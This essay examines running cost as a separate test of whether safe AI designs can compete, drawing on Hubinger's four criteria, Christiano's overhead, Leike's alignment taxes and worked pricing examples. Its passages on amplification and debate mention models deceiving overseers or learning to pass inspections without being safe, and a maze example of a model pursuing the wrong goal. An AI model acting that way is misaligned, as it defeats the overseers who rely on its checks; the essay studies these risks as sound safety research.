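# Running cost as a separate test of whether a safe AI design can compete

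## What it costs to run an AI model, and how safe designs are judged

The running cost of an AI model is the cost of the computing it needs each time someone uses it. Many proposals for safer AI add to that computing. For example, a filter may read every question, a second model may check every answer, copies of a model may argue opposing sides before a judge, or the model may reason for longer before it replies.

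Suppose two AI assistants cost the same to train and score equally well on every test of ability. The first shows its answer as it writes. The second drafts an answer, sends the question and draft to another model, and shows the answer only if that model approves it. This check stops some harmful answers that the first assistant would have shown. A buyer who compares only training budgets and test scores will find no difference between the assistants, but their price and response time differ on every use, by an amount that depends on how companies run the models and charge for them.

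### Training, inference and tokens

Developers train a model by passing enormous quantities of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. Inference is the use of the finished model, with its parameters fixed, to answer questions. Both run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Training eventually ends, but inference continues for as long as people use the model. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), a study from the research group Epoch, puts total spending on inference at a level comparable to the original training cost, and in some cases above it.

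Models read and write text in tokens, and companies charge by the token. According to *Pricing*, the price list of the AI company Anthropic, an English token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Input tokens (what the model reads) and output tokens (what it writes) have separate rates, and output usually costs five times as much. Erdil attributes the gap to hardware. A chip can process all the tokens of a question in parallel, but it has to write the answer one token at a time, which leaves much of its capacity idle. In Anthropic's sample bill for an hour of programming help, the model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. The input costs 25 cents, the output costs 37.5 cents, and an hourly charge adds 8 cents, so output accounts for more than half of the bill but less than a quarter of the tokens.

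The same arithmetic works for the two assistants. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for the company's strongest generally available model, lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If each assistant reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500, an answer costs 2.8 cents. The checking model, if it charges the same rates, reads the question and the draft (1,500 tokens) and writes a 100-token verdict for another 1.6 cents, so the checked answer costs 57 percent more. If a much cheaper model could do the checking well enough, the difference would shrink to a few percent.

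Prices are a rough guide to costs, since they include the seller's margin. Erdil estimated that competing companies selling two open models in 2024 charged less than twice what it cost to rent the chips. A company that is the only seller of its model has more freedom to charge above cost.

Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and the company may keep that reasoning hidden. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's models, explains that customers pay for these hidden reasoning tokens at the output rate. In the guide's example, the model produces 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning, so the customer reads 162 tokens and pays for more than seven times as many. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) reports that in measurements of OpenAI's models, hidden reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to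 one. Customers can adjust the amount of reasoning with an effort setting, which on some models runs from "none" to "xhigh". They can also cap the total number of tokens, but a model that reaches the cap while still reasoning returns no answer, and OpenAI warns that it may charge the customer anyway.

### Two kinds of waiting

Latency, the time a user waits, depends on how soon the answer starts to appear and how fast the rest follows. The IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft on how to measure these systems, calls the initial wait the time to first token and treats it as what makes an interactive product feel responsive.

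The two parts come from two phases of the computation. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, write the total time as the time the chip needs to read the question, plus the number of output tokens multiplied by the time per token. Reading time depends on the length of the question. Time per token depends mostly on the hardware and the model, and it also grows with the number of other users the chip is serving.

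Suppose that reading takes half a second and that the models write 50 tokens a second. The first assistant's user sees a word after half a second and has the whole 500-token answer after 10.5 seconds. The second assistant's user sees nothing while the model writes the draft, or during the further 2.5 seconds the checker takes to read it and write its verdict. The whole answer then appears at once, after 13 seconds. The check makes the wait for the full answer about a quarter longer and the wait for the first word 26 times as long.

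Hidden reasoning also delays the answer. At 50 tokens a second, the 1,024 reasoning tokens in the OpenAI example take about 20 seconds. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis therefore reports a separate figure, the time to first answer token, which includes the time a model spends reasoning, according to the firm's *Benchmarking Methodology*. OpenAI suggests asking the model for a short preamble before the deeper reasoning, so that the user has something to read while waiting.

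### Why sharing a chip makes answers cheaper and slower

A chip that serves one user at a time wastes most of its capacity. To produce a single token it has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and then do about two arithmetic operations with each. Fetching takes far longer than the arithmetic. If the chip handles many requests together, in a batch, one fetch serves them all. Erdil begins with a simple formula for this:

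chip time per token = the larger of *pN* / (*bM*) and 2*N* / *C*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes per parameter, *M* the bytes the memory delivers per second, *C* the arithmetic operations the chip does per second, and *b* the number of requests in the batch. The first term is for fetching the parameters from memory, which the chip does once for the whole batch. The second is for the arithmetic, which it does separately for each request. The chip does both at the same time, so the slower one determines the speed. The cost per token falls as the batch grows, until the two terms are equal at *b* = *pC* / (2*M*). For Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip, with two bytes per parameter, this batch size is about 300.

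In the formula, users lose no speed by sharing a chip up to a certain batch size. Beyond that size, each extra request slows everyone down and saves nothing. Real systems begin to slow down sooner because the chip also stores a record of each conversation and has to fetch it separately for every user. Large models also run across several chips, and the traffic between the chips grows with the batch. Once Erdil adds these effects, fast service often requires smaller batches, which cost more per token.

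In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) measured how the cost of running a model changes with the number of requests arriving per second. The test varied only that rate, running Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on one H100 rented at $6.98 an hour. Each request was 512 tokens long and called for a 256-token reply.

| Requests per second | Median wait for the first token | Time per later token (slowest 1 percent) | Cost per million output tokens |
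|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 ms | 7 ms | $7.60 |
| 10 | 49 ms | 12 ms | $0.79 |
| 25 | 114 ms | 38 ms | $0.37 |
| 50 | 418 ms | 71 ms | $0.32 |
| 100 | 2,561 ms | 76 ms | $0.31 |

Raising the load from 1 to 25 requests a second cuts the cost by a factor of twenty and adds less than a tenth of a second to the median user's wait for the first token. Going from 25 to 100 cuts the cost by only another sixth, while the wait grows from about a tenth of a second to more than two and a half seconds because requests have to queue. At 200, the wait is even longer and the cost is the same.

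A company that promises its customers speed can't run at the lowest-cost point on this curve. Patil gives the example of a promise that 99 percent of users get their first token within 300 milliseconds and later tokens at no more than 50 milliseconds each. The small model can meet these limits at up to 25 requests a second, at 18 percent above the lowest possible cost. Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model on two chips, can meet them only up to 10 requests a second, at 91 percent above the lowest possible cost.

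The dollar figures come from running a small model on random text instead of real conversations, with some of the usual cost-saving techniques switched off, so Patil treats them as upper bounds. They also assume that someone else pays for the second chip in the rented machine; otherwise the small model's costs double. The shape of the curve, unlike the dollar figures, carries over to other set-ups, and it matters for the assistant with the checker. On these numbers, a checking model that gets one request a second costs about twenty times as much per token as the same model at 25 a second. The cost of the check therefore depends on how busy the checker is and how long users will wait.

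Companies sell different points on this curve as separate products. Anthropic charges half price for batch jobs, which are large sets of requests that do not need an immediate answer. It also offers Claude Fable 5.2 at up to 2.5 times its normal speed for twice the price. McDougall and Sankaralingam describe what buyers of a premium service get as "the right to not batch aggressively".

### Costs paid once and costs paid on every use

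A developer pays for training once per model and can spread the expense over every answer the model gives. If training costs *F*, each answer costs *c* to produce, and the model gives *n* answers in its lifetime, the average cost of an answer is *F* / *n* + *c*. As *n* grows, *F* / *n* approaches zero, but *c* stays the same.

Which of two safety measures costs less can depend on how many answers the model gives. Suppose one developer makes a model safer with $10 million of extra training, and another gets the same safety from a check that adds 1.6 cents to each answer. After a million answers, the check has cost $16,000, far less than the training. The costs are equal at 625 million answers, and beyond that the check costs more. A service that gives a million answers a day would reach that point in about 21 months, and one that gives a hundred million a day would reach it in less than a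 week.

Training is a one-time cost only while the model stays in service. A developer who replaces its model every few months has fewer answers to spread that cost over, and may have to pay for the extra safety training again with each new version. Who pays the recurring cost depends on how the company charges. A company that bills by the token can pass the 1.6 cents on to its customers, who may then consider a cheaper rival. A company that gives its assistant away or charges a flat monthly fee has to absorb the cost itself, and its most active users cost it the most.

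### Four questions to ask of a safe design

Hubinger (2020) asks the same four questions of each proposal in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. He wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, before most of these price lists existed. The proposals include debate between models, and several in which a person works with a model's help and developers then train the model to imitate the two working together.

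- **Outer alignment** concerns the goal that the developers train for. If a model really did pursue that goal, would people like the result?
- **Inner alignment** concerns what the training produces. Can the procedure guarantee that the model is in fact trying to achieve the goal its developers trained it on, and not some other goal that happened to look the same during training?
- **Training competitiveness** asks whether a team, or a group of teams, with a reasonable lead over its rivals could afford the training procedure without throwing that lead away.
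- **Performance competitiveness** asks whether the finished system would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI, or in economic terms, whether it would fill the niches that are waiting for such a system.

The first two questions are about safety. The last two are there because safety alone is easy to achieve. Hubinger points out that a proposal to do nothing has no chance of directly causing a catastrophe but is still unacceptable, because other developers would go on building whatever they were going to build. A safe system reduces the danger only if it changes what happens, and Hubinger names some ways it could. It could show others how to build safe AI, be capable enough to help with further safety research, or give its makers a large enough lead to head off the risk themselves. An assistant that hardly anyone uses does little of this, and the harmful answers its checker would have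 stopped still reach people through the assistants they use instead.

Earlier writers had mostly treated competitiveness as one thing. Hubinger found the notion "a bit of a murky concept" and split it into the cost of making the system and the usefulness of the result. The two assistants from the beginning cost the same to make and do equally well on every test, but one costs 1.6 cents more per answer and shows its user an empty screen for 13 seconds. That difference could be treated as a defect in performance, as part of the total price of safety, or as a separate question.

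## The view that training and performance are enough

Someone who uses only Hubinger's two questions about competitiveness can still account for the 1.6 cents that the checker adds to each answer. What a developer spends before release counts under training, and anything that makes the finished assistant less attractive to its users, including a higher price or a longer wait, can count under performance. Hubinger does not make the argument in quite this form, but he explains why he wanted two headings, and he defines performance broadly enough for price to fit under it.

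### Reasons for two headings

Hubinger gave his reasons in a 2020 online discussion. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo 2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, had divided competitiveness into three kinds. In that scheme, a system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals or better. It is cost-competitive if it costs less than its rivals "to build and/or operate", and date-competitive if developers can create it as early as its rivals or not much later.

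Hubinger evidently wrote the first comment under AI Impacts' *Three Kinds of Competitiveness*. The commenter had "recently taken to" splitting competitiveness into training competitiveness, the difficulty of training a system to succeed at its objective, and "objective" competitiveness, the usefulness of a system that does succeed. The commenter thought of renaming the second "performance competitiveness", the term that Hubinger's paper introduced that May.

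Hubinger makes this split mainly because it shows designers whether a weak proposal needs a stronger objective or a better training process. In a case from Kokotajlo's reply, a system has an objective that would in theory make it very capable, but training goes wrong and the system ends up pursuing something else. Kokotajlo's scheme counts this only as poor performance, whereas under Hubinger's the designers can tell that they should keep the objective and work on the training.

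The split also matches the one that Hubinger already used for safety. Together the four questions form a square:

| | Is it safe? | Can it compete? |
|---|---|---|
| The objective | Outer alignment: would people like a model that really pursued it? | Performance competitiveness: would that model do the jobs people want done? |
| The training process | Inner alignment: does training produce a model that pursues the objective? | Training competitiveness: can a team afford the process and keep its lead? |

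Hubinger illustrates the safety column in an interview, Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment* (2020). Developers train a model on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then move it to larger mazes where the arrow is somewhere else. The model may be very good at finding the arrow instead of the exit. The objective of reaching the exit was sound, but training could not distinguish a model that heads for exits from one that heads for arrows. The competitiveness column separates two problems in the same way. There may be little demand for solving mazes, which no change to the training will alter. Or many people may want mazes solved, but the training takes so many practice mazes that a rival finishes first.

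This arrangement saves work when two proposals share an objective. Two of the eleven in Hubinger's paper train a model to imitate a person who is working with the model's help, and they differ only in how overseers look for deception. In one, the overseers inspect the model at intervals, while in the other their verdict is part of what the model trains on throughout. Hubinger gives both the same assessment on outer alignment and on performance, so only the training process is left to compare. Continuous oversight might prevent deception, whereas inspection at intervals has to catch it after it starts. But continuous oversight might also take far more of the overseers' time, or teach the model to pass the inspection without being safe.

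### Judging a proposal by its limit

Hubinger judges the performance of several proposals by asking what they would become with unlimited training. The clearest case is amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who has the model's help. After each round of training, the person works with the improved model, and the model learns to imitate this stronger combination. With unlimited training, the model would behave like an enormous tree of people who consult one another. The researcher Paul Christiano named this tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

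Performance then depends on whether such a tree could solve the hard problems people want advanced AI for. It could if a person can always break a task that is too hard into easier pieces, but not if some of the tasks depend on flashes of insight that no tree of people can reproduce. In a variant of amplification, the model is trained to win the person's approval instead of imitating anyone. It might produce ideas that no person would have had, which would make it more useful than the tree. It might also produce ideas that sound convincing but are worthless, and if their faults take years to show, the method will look better than it is.

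Hubinger addresses the work of consulting a whole tree only indirectly. If each person in a tree consults three others, and the tree goes five levels down, a single answer takes the work of 364 people. A model that has learned to imitate the tree answers alone. Hubinger notes that the model may have to heavily compress what it imitates, but he treats this as a condition of competitive training. The compression would also save work on every question users asked.

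Hubinger treats debate similarly. In Hubinger's version, a person judges, and the two copies of the model can question each other's earlier statements and use transparency tools (methods for reading what a network is doing from its internal workings) to look for signs of deception in each other. For performance, Hubinger relies on a theorem that arbitrarily strong debaters who can cross-examine each other can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in NEXP. Polynomial time grows only moderately with the size of the problem, whereas proposed solutions to NEXP problems can take exponentially long to check. For approval-based amplification, the corresponding class is NP, a much easier class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, so debate might perform significantly better. Hubinger adds that no real model is arbitrarily strong and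 that the practical difference may be very small.

The theorem limits the judge's work but not the debaters'. A system could meet this standard and still need more computing for one answer than anybody would pay for. Hubinger does not discuss this, although he counts the judge's time among the resources training requires. Self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself, had produced very strong players of Go and of the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft. Debate needs human involvement, so developers can collect much less training data than with self-play.

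Debate, as Hubinger describes it, costs no more to run after release than an ordinary model. The debater who speaks first can choose which answer to defend, and with enough training it will choose the one most likely to win. If honest answers win most often, it will open with an honest answer, and the developers can release that model without the opponent or the judge. If the debate takes place only in training, there is no need for a separate test of its running cost.

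### When a person costs too much

Running cost does affect the assessment of one proposal, microscope AI. Developers train a model only to predict some body of data, use transparency tools to find out what it has learned, and pass the knowledge on to people, who make the decisions, so no AI acts in the world. Hubinger considers performance perhaps the biggest doubt about this design, partly because it would not help with low-level decisions "in amounts where it's too expensive to hire a human". If an organisation makes only a few important decisions, such as those of a chief executive, including a person is fairly cheap. Customers may even pay extra for this, since people can find it easier to negotiate with another person.

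If someone who earns $30 an hour spends six minutes on each decision, each decision costs $3. A company can easily pay that for a hundred decisions a year about which products to launch, but not for a million decisions a day about which emails are spam, even if the person never makes a mistake. The objection to microscope AI is therefore about a cost that recurs with every decision. Hubinger counts it under performance because the design would leave an economic niche unfilled.

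The same reasoning applies to the assistant with the checker. If customers will not pay 4.4 cents for an answer when a rival charges 2.8, the assistant does not fill its niche, however good its answers are. This argument is the best evidence that the two headings can cover running cost, but Hubinger does not apply it to the other ten proposals.

### The exchange over operating cost

In his 2020 comment, Hubinger suggested that training competitiveness broadly covers Kokotajlo's cost and date together. Kokotajlo replied in the AI Impacts thread that he agreed, unless operating an AI system turned out to be an important part of its cost. In that case the two schemes would differ, because his cost heading includes operation and Hubinger's training heading does not. He did not expect this to matter in practice, since he thought operating costs would be "much less relevant to controlling the future"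 than the costs of creating the system, such as training, data-gathering and infrastructure.

Kokotajlo's prediction was about power, so budgets alone cannot settle it. Erdil's finding that companies spend about as much on inference as on training shows that operating cost is large, which was Kokotajlo's condition, but not that it decides who controls the future. If the first project to build a very powerful system wins everything, it can win even if that system is ruinously expensive to run. But in one of the three futures Kokotajlo imagined, AI gradually takes over the economy and the cheapest and most capable designs prevail. The cost of running billions of AI systems would then be hard to treat as minor. Another commenter in the thread thought a developer could more easily bear a large handicap in building than in running. The commenter's example of a running cost was a design that still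 needs human feedback long after release.

In a related argument later that year, one reader of Hubinger's paper doubted that training and performance were separate at all. If more training always brings more ability, a model that performs badly just needs more training. Another commenter answered that developers pay for training once but bear a shortfall in performance repeatedly, so weakness in training is the lesser problem. Someone replied that this makes no difference if long enough training can always remove the shortfall, since then only the rate of improvement matters. The person who replied still wanted to keep the two headings, because most training set-ups eventually level off, as the rating of the game-playing program AlphaZero did, and need better methods to go further. The first reader accepted this for a single model but not for a family of models, since GPT-3 presumably cost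 more to train than GPT-2 and gave better results.

All of them argued about ability and did not mention the computing needed for each answer. The point about recurrence applies even more directly to that computing. More training may bring a weak model up to standard, but the checker still has to read every draft unless developers can train the check into the model itself.

A defender of the two headings can answer that a slow or expensive assistant is a worse product. One commenter in the AI Impacts thread took that view of speed, with Internet Explorer as the example. The reply was that a faster AI with no side effects would improve on both performance and cost. Counting speed and expense as part of performance is reasonable, but it weakens Hubinger's main argument for the split, which was that each heading shows what to repair. Poor performance was supposed to mean that a proposal needs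 a stronger objective, but the assistant with the checker has a good objective and needs a cheaper checker.

### Why running cost hardly came up in 2020

Hubinger does not explain why the paper leaves out running cost almost everywhere. Two documented features of the analysis may explain the omission, but this is an inference.

Most of the proposals produce a single trained model and use the extra machinery only during training. In the last of the eleven, developers train a question-answering model alongside an agent that learns by trial and reward, then discard the agent and release the question-answerer. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hubinger describes deploying a model as deploying the particular set of parameters found in training. Such a system costs about as much to run as any other model of its size, so almost all the added cost of making it safe comes from training.

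The other feature is the reasoning from limiting cases. Hubinger notes that amplification would reach the full tree of people only with infinite data, training time and model size. The running cost of an answer is not meaningful for an infinitely large model.

The state of the technology probably mattered too, though the only evidence for this is the dates. The successful predictive model that Hubinger names in the paper is GPT-2, from 2019, which had no effort setting and no hidden reasoning. Companies began to sell models that reason at length before answering only in 2024. In 2020 there was little reason to expect that a setting could make the same model use many times as much computing on the same question.

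### New names in 2023

By 2023 researchers had found that models can solve harder problems if they write out their reasoning step by step. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, discussed this practice at length and still divided competitiveness into two parts, training and performance. Their strategy treats a language model as a predictor. The user describes a situation in which a trustworthy person would be writing, and the model predicts what that person would write. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the strategy can reduce the danger from AI only if its alignment tax, the extra cost of making a system safe, is not too large.

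They renamed the training half "implementation competitiveness" and kept "performance competitiveness" for the other. A proposal fails on implementation if the model is significantly harder to obtain than the alternatives, for instance because it takes more computing power or data. It fails on performance if other AI systems would easily outcompete the model. These names replace longer ones from Hubinger's earlier work, in which developers state a training goal (the model they want) and a training rationale (why their training should produce it).

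Neither definition mentions the cost of running the model. Hubinger and colleagues expect their precautions to add some overhead to "the implementation and use" of a model, since people would have to be much more careful about the situations they describe to it. They hope the overhead will not be extreme, and they discuss it under implementation, whereas in 2020 the recurring expense of a human decision-maker counted against performance.

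One of Hubinger and colleagues' suggestions would add much more to the cost of each answer. A model that predicts what a helpful person would say will claim to be human if a user asks. To fix this, they propose that one model write the answer as a person would and a second model turn it into the equivalent answer from an AI. The first assistant's answer costs 2.8 cents. A second model that charges the same rates, reads that answer and writes it out again at the same length would add 2.4 cents, or 86 percent. They consider whether the fix could make the model less safe, but not what the second model would cost.

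They discuss step-by-step reasoning under performance. They think it very likely that nobody will be able to use a predictive model competitively without it, in part because it gives the model more computation. They worry that the model may not use that computation well, because to stay safe it has to reason as a person would, in steps that suit people and may not be the ones the model does best. They count the additional computation only as a source of ability, although users pay for it again with every question.

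## The view that all costs reduce to one overhead figure

Paul Christiano usually combines performance and cost into a single figure. In a 2020 comment on AI Impacts' essay about three kinds of competitiveness, he wrote that people can in most cases trade one for the other continuously, so he thinks of a design as "competitive with X% overhead". If a safe model gives slightly worse answers than its rival, its owner can spend more on each answer until the answers are as good. The extra spending is then the only thing left to compare.

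Christiano accepted that performance and cost are sometimes distinct, but he thought there were few examples. Even the advantage of nuclear weapons can be expressed as a cost, namely the extra expense of an equally destructive bombing campaign with conventional explosives. In a 2019 talk, which Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry quotes, he had already described a gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its owner wants and one that is more competent. He called the gap an alignment tax, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

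On this view the assistant with the checker has an overhead of 57 percent, and nobody has to decide whether the weakness is in training or in performance. A single figure also gives designers a target. Another comment in the thread, apparently also by Christiano, set the goal for amplification at an overhead of about 10 percent. The overhead stays small if judging the model's attempts takes little computing compared with training, or if developers need to judge only a minority of them. The comment left open whether that is possible, and a later one acknowledged that the best version of amplification at the time was neither competitive nor safe at larger scale.

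### Comparing in steps of 10 percent

Christiano also gave advice on measuring the overhead when two technologies are far apart. Given a series of technologies, each 10 percent cheaper than the one before for the same work, he would measure how much better the last is than the first by counting the 10 percent steps between them. He would not try to work out how much someone would have to spend on the first to match the last.

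After 66 such steps, the work costs about a thousandth of what it did. But spending a thousand times more on the old technology is usually not a real option. Someone with a thousand times GPT-2's budget would build something else rather than run GPT-2 a thousand times over, and it is hard to know in advance what they would build. A company can, however, take a 10 percent step by spending that much more on what it already has and seeing what happens. The two assistants are a little over four steps apart, which is close enough to compare directly.

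The same difficulty arises in research on training methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares two methods by how much computing the newer one needs to match the older. If the older method uses an amount *C*, the newer one needs *C* / *f*(*C*), and *f* can change with *C*. A method that halves the computing needed for a small model may reduce it by much more, or much less, for a large one. The overhead of safety measures could also change with scale, in which case a 10 percent overhead on a small model would be weak evidence about the overhead on a model a thousand times larger.

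### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's safety team, divided the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is any ability that a model loses when developers align it. A development tax is the effort and money that goes into aligning it, such as researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time between having a raw model and having one aligned well enough to release.

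Leike's examples come from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human ratings to follow instructions. His rough guess was that its development cost between 5 and 20 percent of what GPT-3 had cost. He thought most of that expense did not depend on model size, but added that developers have reason to spend more on aligning a larger model because it costs more to develop. The delay for GPT-3 was about nine months. By the time of the post, OpenAI could do the same work in three months by reusing much of the data and code. Leike warned against projecting this trend forward, because more capable models will at some point need new alignment methods.

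Performance can also improve. In human ratings, a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. While training the first InstructGPT, OpenAI saw scores fall on some tests of question answering and translation, but recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. Leike thought most customers would prefer InstructGPT to a raw model of similar size even if the raw model used much more computing for each answer, in which case the tax is negative.

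Merging the three taxes into one percentage requires knowing how many answers the model will give, because developers pay some of the taxes once and others on every answer. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and 2.8 cents per answer to run, and that making it safe adds 15 percent to the first cost and 57 percent to the second. The safe version costs 16 percent more in total after a hundred million answers and 56 percent more after a hundred billion. The delay before release is even harder to include, because someone has to estimate what the company would have earned in that time.

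### Turning a lost score into extra computing

Leike's measure of the performance tax comes closest to Christiano's overhead. Researchers had usually reported how many points an aligned model lost on standard tests. Leike proposed measuring how much more inference computing the model needs to regain those points. If it needs *T* percent more to match the raw model's score, the tax is *T* percent.

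One way to use the extra computing is best-of-n, in which the model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the best. In Leike's first example, the aligned model needs best-of-2 on every task, so it does twice the work and the tax is 100 percent. In the second, it needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, and Leike multiplies 4 by 10 percent to get 40 percent.

The second answer is wrong if the tax means extra computing, as a commenter pointed out under *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a post that summarises Leike's. The model does four times the usual work on 10 percent of the tasks and the usual work on the rest, so the total is 40 + 90 = 130 percent of the original, or 30 percent extra. Leike's 40 percent includes the one answer per task that the model would have written anyway, which his first example leaves out. In general, best-of-*n* on a fraction *q* of tasks adds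 *q*(*n* − 1) times the original computing.

These figures cover only the writing of the answers. Something must also choose among them, and the total cost depends on how that is done. The first assistant in the opening example reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500 for 2.8 cents. A second draft adds 2 cents if the company charges for reading the question only once, so best-of-2 costs 71 percent more than a single answer. If another model at the same rates then reads the question and both drafts and writes a 100-token verdict, that adds another 2 cents, bringing the increase to 143 percent. Leike's figure of 100 percent lies between the two.

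### A check that costs no points

The assistant with the checker scores as well as its rival on every test. It has no lost performance to recover, so its performance tax is zero by Leike's measure, although each answer costs 57 percent more. The extra cost does not belong under development, since it recurs with every use, or under time to deployment. It therefore fits none of Leike's three categories, even though Leike's general definition, any additional cost of aligning a system, covers it.

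Christiano's overhead does cover running cost, because it compares total spending at equal quality, whatever caused the difference. Leike's tax could cover it too with a small change. It would count all the extra computing the safe system needs to match the raw model's score, whether for repairing lost ability or for checking. These two parts do not always simply add up. If the safe model needs best-of-2, the overhead is 100 + 57 = 157 percent when the checker reads only the chosen draft, but 100 + 2 × 57 = 214 percent when it reads both drafts before one is chosen.

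The overhead figure also depends on how much safety the developer wants. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) describes a method that steers a model while it writes by mixing in another model's predictions. In its usual setting, the method slows answers by a factor of 4.6 to 6.6, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model goes from 3.3 seconds per answer to 16.9. A faster setting keeps about 80 percent of the safety gain and only about doubles the time per answer. The method's overhead is therefore roughly 100 percent or 400 percent depending on the setting, and neither figure means much without the safety level.

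### What researchers counted in 2025 and 2026

*ALIGNBEAM* is unusual in reporting slowdown. Recent work on the cost of safety mostly measures only lost ability, so few seem to have adopted Leike's conversion into computing. *Safety Tax* (2025) popularised the problem for reasoning models. Teaching a model to reason weakened its safety, and later safety training restored safety but reduced its reasoning ability, which is the "tax" of the title. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the score before safety training minus the score after it. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) uses the same subtraction for reasoning and sets the tax at zero if the score does not fall. By that definition the checker adds no tax, however much computing it uses.

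Other measures have less to do with computing. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic text about AI to a model's training data, measures the tax by lost ability and by how complicated a method is to put in place. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) tests whether safety reduces answer quality more in some languages than in others. It compares four open models with versions that have had their refusals removed, using another model to judge which answer is better. The judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, in case the order affects its judgement. The resulting win rate shows that something was lost but not what it would cost to recover it.

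*Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) gives a figure closer to Christiano's. It proposes building models from separate modules and confining dangerous abilities to some of them, so that overseers can more easily follow what a model is doing. It argues that similar designs lose ability "equivalent to only a few percentage points in cost". The design should also be cheaper to run, because only some modules would run for each token, and this saving might be enough by itself to persuade AI companies to adopt it. This is an estimate for a design that nobody has yet built at scale, but it expresses both the loss and the saving in terms of cost.

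The approach is common outside safety research. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) track the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) explains that raw scores are a poor unit because a 5 percent gain on one test may reflect more ability than a 5 percent gain on another. It converts a gain into the extra training computing that would have produced the same improvement. Safety researchers could use these tools to build a common measure, but they would still have to choose between a unit that developers pay for once, such as training, and one that they pay for with every answer.

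### What a better answer is worth

Replying to Christiano's comment, Kokotajlo said that a single figure may work in most cases, but that the chance of failure for AI was large enough to justify keeping performance and cost separate. He argued that the exchange rate between them varies. In a future where AI gradually takes over the economy, he suggested, doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter. In a future where a few factions try to outwit each other, it might be worth as much as cutting the price to a hundredth. A safe system half as intelligent as its rival would then have an overhead of 300 percent in the first future and 9,900 percent in the second. He preferred to state the differences in cost and capability as two numbers.

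Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Christiano and Kokotajlo were measuring different things. Christiano's overhead is the extra spending needed to make the safe system's answers as good as the rival's. Kokotajlo's exchange rate is what quality is worth to the people who need it. Where extra spending can close the quality gap, the overhead is the same in both of Kokotajlo's futures, though people may be more willing to pay it in one of them. His objection has force where spending cannot close the gap, because a single number can then come only from asking the buyers, who will disagree.

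Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, show how much the buyer matters. They give every model one dollar figure per question:

expected cost = *C* + *λ*<sub>L</sub> × *L* + *λ*<sub>E</sub> × (chance of an error)

*C* is the price of running the model and *L* is the time it takes. The two *λ*s are what the buyer would pay to save a unit of time and to avoid one error. In a test of six models on hard mathematics questions, the models that reason at length are the better buy as soon as a mistake costs more than one cent, if time is free. If a minute of waiting costs $10, a mistake has to cost $10 before those models are the better buy, even though all the models and their scores are the same.

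Zellinger and Thomson give two examples of buyers. One is a hospital that uses a model for medical notes, where an error might cost over $100 and a minute of waiting $1. The other is an online shop that uses a model in its search box, where an error might cost $1. For the hospital, the checker's 1.6 cents and extra 2.5 seconds per answer cost just under 6 cents in total, so the check pays for itself if it prevents one error per 1,700 answers or so. The shop would need it to prevent one error per 62 answers even if customers did not mind waiting, and Zellinger and Thomson note that customers mind every tenth of a second.

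The price of an error is also the least reliable number in the formula. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson multiply an average malpractice payment of about $500,000 by a chance of roughly one in 1,500 that a mistaken diagnosis leads to a claim, which gives $333. The same passage also puts the figure at about $1,000. Both figures cover what errors cost the doctor's side in court and leave out most of the harm to patients. Safety measures often protect people other than the buyer, so they will tend to look too expensive if errors are priced only by what they cost the buyer.

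### Losses that more computing does not repair

Leike's *T* exists only if some amount of extra computing restores the score. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested this for factual questions in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They had 14 reasoning models answer three sets of questions with increasing amounts of reasoning, without letting them look anything up. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens and got almost exactly the same share right. GPT-5 improved by 3 to 5 percent on one of the sets between low and medium effort, then stopped improving. Some models did worse. With more reasoning, gpt-oss-20b attempted questions it had previously declined and got many of them wrong.

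They also prove a limit that does not depend on the models of 2025. A fact such as a stranger's birthday does not follow from anything else, so a model either met it in training or did not. Thinking longer, or writing many answers and comparing them, only rearranges what the model already contains. If a question has *m* equally likely answers and the model holds *I* units of information about the right one, then

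chance of a wrong answer ≥ 1 − (*I* + log 2) / log *m*

If the model has no information about a birthday (*I* = 0) and there are 365 possible answers (*m* = 365), it will be wrong at least 88 percent of the time, however much computing it uses. Pure guessing is wrong even more often, since the bound is loose. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a search tool, extra computing helped again, raising accuracy on a set of hard research questions from 41 to 53 percent. Without the tool, nearly twenty times as much reasoning did not change accuracy and raised the rate of wrong answers by more than 10 percent.

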